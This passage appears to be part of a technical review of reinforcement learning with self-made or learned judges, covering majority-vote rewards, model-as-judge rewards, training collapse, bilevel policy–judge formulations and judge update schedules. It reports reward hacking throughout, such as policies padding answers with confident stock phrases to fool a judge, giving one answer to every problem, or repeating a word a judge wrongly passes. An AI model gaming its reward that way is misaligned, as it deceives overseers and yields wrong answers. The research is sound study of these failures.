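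Majority voting judges every solution correctly when the most common answer is right, but it rejects every right solution when that answer is wrong. Suppose 5 of the 32 solutions give the same wrong answer, 2 are right, and the other 25 give wrong answers that all differ. $T$ is 0 and $F$ is 5/30, so the difference is −0.17 and the right answer becomes rarer. Yet 25 of the 32 rewards are correct, because the 25 differing wrong answers all correctly receive zero.

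Reward accuracy can therefore make this judge look better than it is. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from TTRL, a similar 2025 method. When training began, only 37% of its majority answers were correct, but 92% of its rewards were correct.

Shafayat and colleagues trained on three sets of competition problems and tested the policy on three others. At its peak, the policy was about twice as accurate as the starting model. When trained on two of the sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a policy trained with true answers. On DAPO, the largest set with 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy from true answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the policy trained with true answers kept improving. Training for more than two passes over one of the other sets also ended in collapse.

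As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After the collapse, the policy wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. When the sampled answers to a given problem all match, they all get the maximum reward. Training also has difficulty moving the policy out of this state, because when all 32 rewards are 1, every advantage is zero. Only the KL penalty still pushes the policy back toward the starting model, and its coefficient was 0.001.

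The votes may also account for less of the early gains than they seem to. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the same model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Random rewards have $T = F$, so the theory predicts no systematic gain. Researchers still dispute the cause, and one possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. The random-reward gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, one of Shafayat's three tests, so they probably can't explain all of the early gains. A repeat with a different model family would be more convincing.

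### Does every self-made reward collapse?

He et al. compared majority voting with several rewards based on the policy's confidence. All of them raised accuracy at first and lowered it later. The starting model affected the timing more than the training settings did.

Gupta and Joshi report that even He's most stable settings collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in around 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising.

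The exception was training on small sets of problems, where He and colleagues saw no collapse even when the majority answer was wrong on every problem at the start. With few problems, the policy may be able to settle on a separate answer to each one without learning a template that works for all of them. Self-made rewards are therefore more suitable for adapting a model to a short list of test problems than for long training on a large collection.

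Average accuracy can also hide losses before any collapse. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority voting in which accuracy stayed flat or rose, although the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%. Sharpening would produce this pattern, since it makes common right answers more reliable and removes rare right answers.

### Asking the model whether it is right

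In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), Rentschler and Roberts prompted the judge with a problem, a full solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability the judge gave to "Yes", rather than the result of a vote. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was both policy and judge, so the judge changed at every step.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in training with true answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer many times. The researchers think the policy exploited a tendency in the judge to agree with confident statements, similar to the one people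 have.

Freezing the judge at its starting weights made little difference to accuracy, so changes in the judge probably weren't the main problem in this experiment.

Adding other judges did not prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the log-probabilities from the policy and three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but the policy learned stock phrases that raised the scores from most of the judges. Since models from different companies shared this weakness, a separate annotator model may be less independent than its origin suggests.

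### How a few true answers can prevent collapse

Rentschler and Roberts then added the true answer to the judge's prompt for a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run when they did this for 10% of problems, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%. The judge still gave the verdict, but on these problems it could compare two numbers, which is much easier than checking a solution.

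They suggest that the true answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The form of the reward may matter too. Suppose the judge says "Yes" with probability 0.95 to an honest right answer and 0.99 to a wrong one padded with stock phrases. When it can see the true answer, the wrong one gets only 0.001. These are the average rewards if it sees the true answer for 1% of the problems:

| Reward | Honest right answer | Padded wrong answer |
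| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.950 | 0.980 |
| Log-probability of "Yes" | −0.051 | −0.079 |

With plain probabilities, the padded answer still gets a higher reward. With logarithms, one confident "No" lowers the reward so much that the honest answer scores higher. The policy can't avoid this risk, because only the judge is given the true answer. Rentschler and Roberts also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Dividing would shrink the large differences on the problems with true answers and magnify the small ones elsewhere, which would remove most of this advantage.

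If this explanation is right, 1% won't be enough for most other rewards, and the other results that Gupta and Joshi collected do vary. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were picked at random.

True answers for a random fifth of the problems could be too little when majority voting scores the rest. A policy that gives the same answer to every problem earns 0 on the labelled fifth and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.8. An honest policy that is right half the time and agrees with its own majority 60% of the time earns $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.58$. With these numbers, honest answers earn more only when true answers cover more than 44% of the problems.

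An experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also describe, needed even more checking. The judge wrongly passed answers containing a particular word, and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with correct rewards. The researchers had to use a perfect checker in every second step to prevent this collapse, and even then the policy kept writing the word.

Outside checks work better when they apply to the label the policy is about to train on. *JURY-RL* (2026) takes a majority vote, then uses the winning answer as a label only if a formal proof confirms it. In one comparison across nine benchmarks, it averaged 35.40, against 35.56 for training on true answers. A wrong majority answer can become a label only if the proof checks the wrong statement, which can happen when the program that translates the problem into formal language makes a mistake.

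### A verifier that improved without true labels

The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*. Their method, CoCoV, uses no true answers, and one network both solves problems and verifies solutions. It treats a problem differently depending on how large a share of the sampled solutions agree:

1. If agreement is high, the majority answer becomes the label for both roles. The policy learns to give that answer, and the verifier learns to accept it and reject the others. The policy also gets a small bonus for correct solutions of unusual length, to keep its solutions varied.
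2. If agreement is moderate, the policy trains on the majority answer and the verifier doesn't train.
3. If agreement is low, the verifier checks each of the leading answers several times. Among the answers that pass more than half of their checks, the one with the most votes becomes the label. If none passes, the problem is skipped.

Li and colleagues chose these zones after measuring where verification helps. Labels chosen by the verifier were up to about 5 points more accurate than majority labels when agreement was low, but the advantage was close to zero when agreement was moderate or high.

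The table compares CoCoV with TTRL and with ordinary GRPO trained on true answers. Each number is an average over six benchmarks. The second number in each cell is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts was right.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.3 / 63.3 | 31.1 / 66.1 |
| TTRL | 32.7 / 51.3 | 38.2 / 59.5 |
| CoCoV | 42.5 / 70.0 | 44.4 / 72.5 |
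| GRPO with true answers | 45.6 / 70.2 | 50.6 / 74.2 |

Models trained with TTRL were more accurate than the untrained models on single attempts but solved fewer problems when given 16 attempts, as expected from sharpening. Training with CoCoV improved both results.

When Li and colleagues froze the verifier, its verdicts became less accurate as the policy changed, and the policy performed worse. The verifier's accuracy rose steadily when they kept training it. So a judge can improve alongside the policy even if every label comes from the policy or the judge.

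The filter on agreement may make this possible. Suppose the majority is right on 95% of the high-agreement problems, 70% of the moderate ones and 30% of the low ones, and the three groups are equally large. A verifier trained on all the majority labels would learn from labels that are 65% accurate. CoCoV's verifier learns mainly from the high-agreement group and can then apply what it has learned to the low-agreement group, where votes are least reliable. The rule for skipping problems also removes some of the cases in which $T - F$ is likely to be negative.

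The filter can't remove mistakes the model makes confidently. If nearly all the solutions contain the same error, the problem counts as high-agreement, and both roles train on the error. The verifier also learns from low-agreement problems, using labels it helped to choose, although CoCoV gives these less weight. Training raises agreement on wrong answers as well as right ones, so the high-agreement group may become less accurate in a longer run. Gupta and Joshi conclude from other methods of this type that stabilising measures without outside labels delay collapse but can't correct a wrong consensus.

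Li and colleagues also report that a version of CoCoV with an extra phase of training beat training on true answers by up to 5 points, but they list its results for only three of the six benchmarks. In the main comparison, CoCoV's single attempts were less accurate on average than those of policies trained on true answers, at both model sizes.

### A collapse without a faulty judge

A policy can also collapse when the judge isn't the cause. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. In one 200-step run, the share of solutions that passed rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and then fell to almost zero.

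The reward came from a program that ran the code, although the title suggests that the model trains on its own judgements. This reward collapsed, whereas the pass rate would have stayed high if the policy had been exploiting gaps in the tests. The cause must therefore lie in how the policy was trained.

The 200-step run used a single seed, and the severity of the collapse varies between Lin's experiments. A separate run on the same model had already fallen to 6% by step 50. Five others, each made of three consecutive 50-step stretches, ended at 22.5% on average, close to where the model began. KL penalties didn't prevent the collapse. Replacing REINFORCE with GRPO raised the final average over ten 20-step stretches from 11.8% to 20.7%, but within each stretch the policy still ended about 17 points below its peak.

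Lin attributes the decline to the policy narrowing to a few brittle behaviors and losing necessary variety. This is plausible, but the main experiments track only the pass rate, which doesn't measure variety directly.

The reward curve is the first clue to why a joint run is failing. Reward stays high if the judge is rewarding errors and falls if the policy's own training is failing. A control run that rewards matching the true answers gives better evidence. Shafayat and colleagues ran one with the same model, algorithm and problems. The policy trained on true answers kept improving past the point where training with majority voting collapsed, so the policy update alone can't explain that collapse.

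## How often should the judge be updated, and which model should move first?

A new label can't correct a judge until the judge trains on it, so the training schedule matters as well as the labels. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.1% of the policy's answers and its odds double every 10 training steps. If developers wait 100 steps, label 640 answers and retrain the judge, half of those answers use the exploit. If they label 64 answers every 10 steps instead, they have a 98% chance of catching it by step 50, when only 3% of the answers use it.

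Frequent updates also cause problems. With 64 pairs of equally good answers per batch, the longer answer will win at least 36 or at most 28 times in about 40% of batches by chance. A judge that fits each batch closely will keep gaining and losing a preference for length, and the policy will follow. The judge may also lose the ability to detect exploits that no longer appear in recent answers. A lower learning rate spreads the judge's training over more batches, which reduces both problems but slows its response to a new exploit. Fast updates also change the reward while the policy is still learning from it, and in the two-variable model, the swings can grow if the judge and the policy both take large steps at once.

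### Comparing rewards after the judge changes

Suppose last week's policy earned an average reward of 3.0 from last week's judge, and this week's policy earns 2.4 from this week's judge. The reward curve has fallen, but scoring both policies' answers with both judges gives a different picture:

| | Last week's judge | This week's judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last week's policy | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| This week's policy | 3.5 | 2.4 |

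Both judges score the new policy at least half a point higher than the old one. The curve fell only because the new judge gives lower scores overall. Scores are comparable only within a column, where they come from the same judge, so developers need to save old answers and rescore them with the new judge. Even then, two judges can agree because they share an error.

### A policy that plans for the next judge

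The policy's answers determine what the judge learns next. A *Stackelberg game* describes this kind of relationship: a leader commits to a choice, a follower responds as well as it can, and the leader takes that response into account in advance. This makes training a *bilevel* problem, in which one optimisation contains the solution to another. Gauthier and colleagues treat the policy, with weights $\theta$, as the leader and the judge, with weights $\phi$, as the follower. If $J$ is the policy's objective and $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the judge that results from retraining on the policy's answers, the exact gradient is

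$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}, \qquad F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the judge as fixed. The second term, the *steering term*, accounts for how a change in the policy changes the next judge, and ordinary alternating training omits it.

Computing the steering term exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every trainable weight in the judge, so Gauthier and colleagues approximate it. Suppose the judge gives an answer a score of $r$ and the label gives its true quality as $U$. One small training step on the squared error, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the score by about

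$$-\eta\,(r - U)\,\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$$

An overrated answer therefore loses points when the judge trains on it. Their method, foresighted policy optimisation, subtracts a multiple of this expected loss from the reward in advance. Suppose the letter that cites an invented law scores 5 but deserves 2, while an honest letter scores 4 and deserves 4. Ordinary training favours the letter with the invented law. If the correction is half the overrating, that letter's reward falls to 3.5, while the honest letter's stays at 4.

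The approximation is safer than the exact term in one respect, because it includes only how training the judge on an answer changes that answer's own score, which moves toward the label. The exact term includes the effect on the judge's scores for everything the policy writes. A policy that followed the exact term could therefore benefit from writing a few bad, curt answers that the judge overrates, if correcting their scores also raised the scores of its usual padded answers. The approximation still depends on accurate labels.

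### How far the theory has been tested

The derivation assumes that the judge's loss has a single minimum and that the judge reaches it. In a small simulation, Gauthier and colleagues checked the condition behind the first assumption, strong convexity, at 81 points during training, and it failed at all of them. Their approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the version with the matrix inverse. Their mathematical analysis of a bad equilibrium covers only an idealised case with a linear judge.

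Their small language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy and a frozen text model with a trainable final layer as the judge. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight answers of at most 32 tokens to one prompt, then trained to imitate the highest-scoring answer. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, another language model preferred the foresighted policy to the ordinary one in 63.2% of comparisons, excluding ties.

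That version had an advantage because it used the simulated labeller's preferences on all eight answers to choose among them. The labeller was also a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, and it preferred answers to which it assigned high probability. Favouring such answers works much like a KL penalty, so the gain may not come from foresight.

A fairer version estimated the judge's errors from how its predictions changed in its latest update, without using labels to choose answers. Its win rate was 54.6%, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 (a two-sided test would give about 0.06). The training runs used a single random seed.

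### A judge that plans for the next policy

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, reverse the roles. Their leader is the reward model, and the follower is the policy that would be optimal for its rewards. The reward model is supposed to predict people's choices between pieces of that policy's behaviour. When its weights $\nu$ change, the predictions change, but so does the behaviour that people compare. The exact gradient therefore includes the term

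$$\mathbb{E}\Big[U_\nu(\tau)\sum_h \nabla_\nu \log \pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}(a_h \mid s_h)\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is the recorded behaviour, $a_h$ is the action in situation $s_h$, and $U_\nu$ measures how well the reward model predicted the choice. Ordinary RLHF leaves this term out.

A possible side effect of the term is that it favours reward models that lead the policy to behaviour where people's choices are easy to predict, whether or not that behaviour is good. A reward model could improve its objective by steering the policy away from hard comparisons.

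Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the reward model's objective shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ updates. Training therefore approaches a point where small changes no longer help, though it may not be the best point. They assume that the policy has a unique optimum for each reward model and that the algorithm can obtain exact first and second derivatives, whereas language-model training gives only noisy estimates.

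They tested the method on simulated robots that walked, opened a door or pressed a button, with programs in place of human teachers. It needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods. These results support including the missing term in small control problems, but the experiments didn't include language models.

Other formulations make different choices. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes STA-RLHF, a 2024 method in which the language model leads and the reward model follows. STA-RLHF nests one optimisation inside the other, while SPAC, also from 2024, updates both levels on a single timescale. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) treats learning a reward from human choices as one case of a broader bilevel problem. Gauthier and colleagues explain that the penalty in this method pushes the follower toward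 the follower's own optimum, so it doesn't restore the steering term. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the leader writes an answer and the follower sees it before responding. Both players are policies, so the theory doesn't address how often to update a judge.

The choice of leader depends partly on how fast each model adapts. If the judge finishes adapting between policy updates, the policy can lead, meaning that its updates can account for the judge's response. Likewise, the judge can lead if the policy finishes adapting between judge updates. In ordinary alternating training, neither model's updates account for the other's response, so updating one first doesn't make it the leader.

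### Two halves of the judging side

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train two models that together act as the judge. In their method, Rubric-ARM, one model writes a rubric and the other uses it to compare two answers. They train the policy only after both models are finished.

The rubric writer and the comparing model both start from Qwen3-8B and first learn by imitation. Then they take turns at reinforcement learning, starting with the comparing model. It trains on stored rubrics, one for each pair of answers, and gets rewards for matching the preference label and for addressing each criterion in the required format. It then stays fixed while the rubric writer trains, earning a reward for rubrics that lead the comparing model to the right choice.

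Xu and colleagues argue that this order reduces gradient variance, meaning random variation in the direction of updates. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct choice under a given rubric, and let $u_j$ and $u_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the comparing model's and rubric writer's outputs. The two variances are

$$V_j = p(1-p)\|u_j\|^2$$

$$V_r = \mathbb{E}_r[p(1-p)\|u_r\|^2] + \mathrm{Var}_r(p\,u_r)$$

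The extra term in $V_r$ comes from differences between rubrics. It is missing from $V_j$ because the comparing model's rubric is fixed.

Their theorem says that $V_r$ is larger than the average $V_j$ if

$$\frac{\|u_r\|}{\|u_j\|} > \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+Cp}}$$

where $C$ measures how much the rubric writer's gradient varies between rubrics. With $p = 0.75$ and $C = 0.2$, the rubric writer's gradient has to be at least 79% as large as the comparing model's. But this condition is little more than the conclusion rearranged. The theorem also compares the gradients of two different models, so it doesn't prove that alternating updates have lower variance than simultaneous ones.

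Xu and colleagues compared the two orders and found that average accuracy over ten benchmarks was 74.8% when the comparing model was trained first and 72.4% when the rubric writer was. About 70% of the difference came from one benchmark for precise instruction following, where accuracy was 41.9% with the comparing model first and 24.4% with the rubric writer first. Training the rubric writer first did better on four of the other nine benchmarks. The average difference shrank to 1.3 points when they took a majority vote over five judgements. This is modest evidence for training the comparing model first. The experiment didn't test updating both models simultaneously.

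The finished pair was still useful as a frozen judge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 46.8 on tests of instruction following and preference before training, 52.3 after training with an earlier reasoning judge, and 55.4 after training with Rubric-ARM.

### When the judge reads the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* tries to reduce the computation that frequent updates require. Its method, R2M, freezes the judge's language model and trains only a scoring layer and an attention module that takes the policy's hidden states as input. Early in training, the score depends mostly on the judge's original features, and the weight on the policy's hidden states grows over time.

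After every policy step, the judge trains on the answers it scored highest and lowest in each group, with the higher-scoring one labeled as better. A second loss is meant to separate the scores within each group.

Several controls help isolate what the hidden states and the updates contribute. The policies trained with GRPO, and the numbers are win rates, with the dialogue result adjusted for answer length:

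| Judge | Dialogue, Llama-3-8B | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Reads hidden states but doesn't train | 25.6% | 51.1% |
| Scoring layer trains, no hidden states | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 35.6% | 81.0% |

Updating only the scoring layer at every training step improved dialogue but made summaries worse. The same happened with another policy algorithm, RLOO, so frequent updates alone are not enough. Replacing the hidden states with random noise removed the gain in dialogue, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information.

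The judge's accuracy on separate dialogue comparisons rose from 72.3% for the original version to as much as 78.6% after R2M training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* also interprets the higher reward curve as a sign of more effective training. The curve is weaker evidence than the accuracy gain because the two reward curves come from different judges, and in R2M the same answer can get a new score when only the policy's weights have changed.

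### Changing one setting at a time

Gauthier and colleagues tested replay in a small simulation with a known true score. The policy chose ten numbers, and the judge, a small neural network, learned to score its choices. Each of 4,000 iterations added five examples. Storing only the latest 1, 50 or 500 examples didn't reliably prevent the true score from collapsing, but keeping the whole history brought the policy close to the optimum. Using a larger judge with 50 stored examples also largely eliminated the collapse.

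The full history contained up to 20,000 examples, so the benefit could come from the amount of data as well as its age. Wolf and colleagues' results with language models point to the same explanation. Sampling 500 examples from the whole history would separate the two effects. The RARO experiment compared training with and without a replay buffer, but didn't vary the buffer's size.

Results on timing are mixed. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, alternating between roles worked better than training both in the same step. But shorter phases did worse in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, and the order of scoring and updating made little difference in PRIME. None of these comparisons varies only the ratio of the two learning rates.

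### Published schedules

| Scheme | When the judge trains | Learning rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bai and colleagues | About once a week | – |
| Wolf and colleagues | Before each round of 6,000 policy steps | – |
| *RL Tango* | After every three policy steps | – |
| Asghari and colleagues | After every 64 choices, before the policy | – |
| Cooper | Every step, after the policy | – |
| RARO | Every step, together with the policy | – |
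| PRIME | Every step, before the policy | Policy $5 \times 10^{-7}$, judge $10^{-6}$ |
| Gauthier and colleagues, language model | Every policy update | Policy $2 \times 10^{-5}$, judge's final layer $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Gauthier and colleagues, simulation | After every 15 policy steps | Policy 0.05 falling to 0.001, judge 0.001 |
| *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* | Every step, after the policy | Judge's trainable parts $10^{-6}$ for dialogue, $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for summaries |

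Very little of this table comes from controlled comparisons. The schemes also differ in their labels, models and batch sizes, so a successful run doesn't show that its schedule was the best one. The learning rates aren't directly comparable either, because changing a judge's final layer has a different effect from changing all its weights. Even when the judge is updated at every step, the policy can change a little or a lot between updates. A more informative test would fix the total number of labels and the policy's training, vary only how often the judge is updated, and measure both the true score and how far the policy moves between updates.
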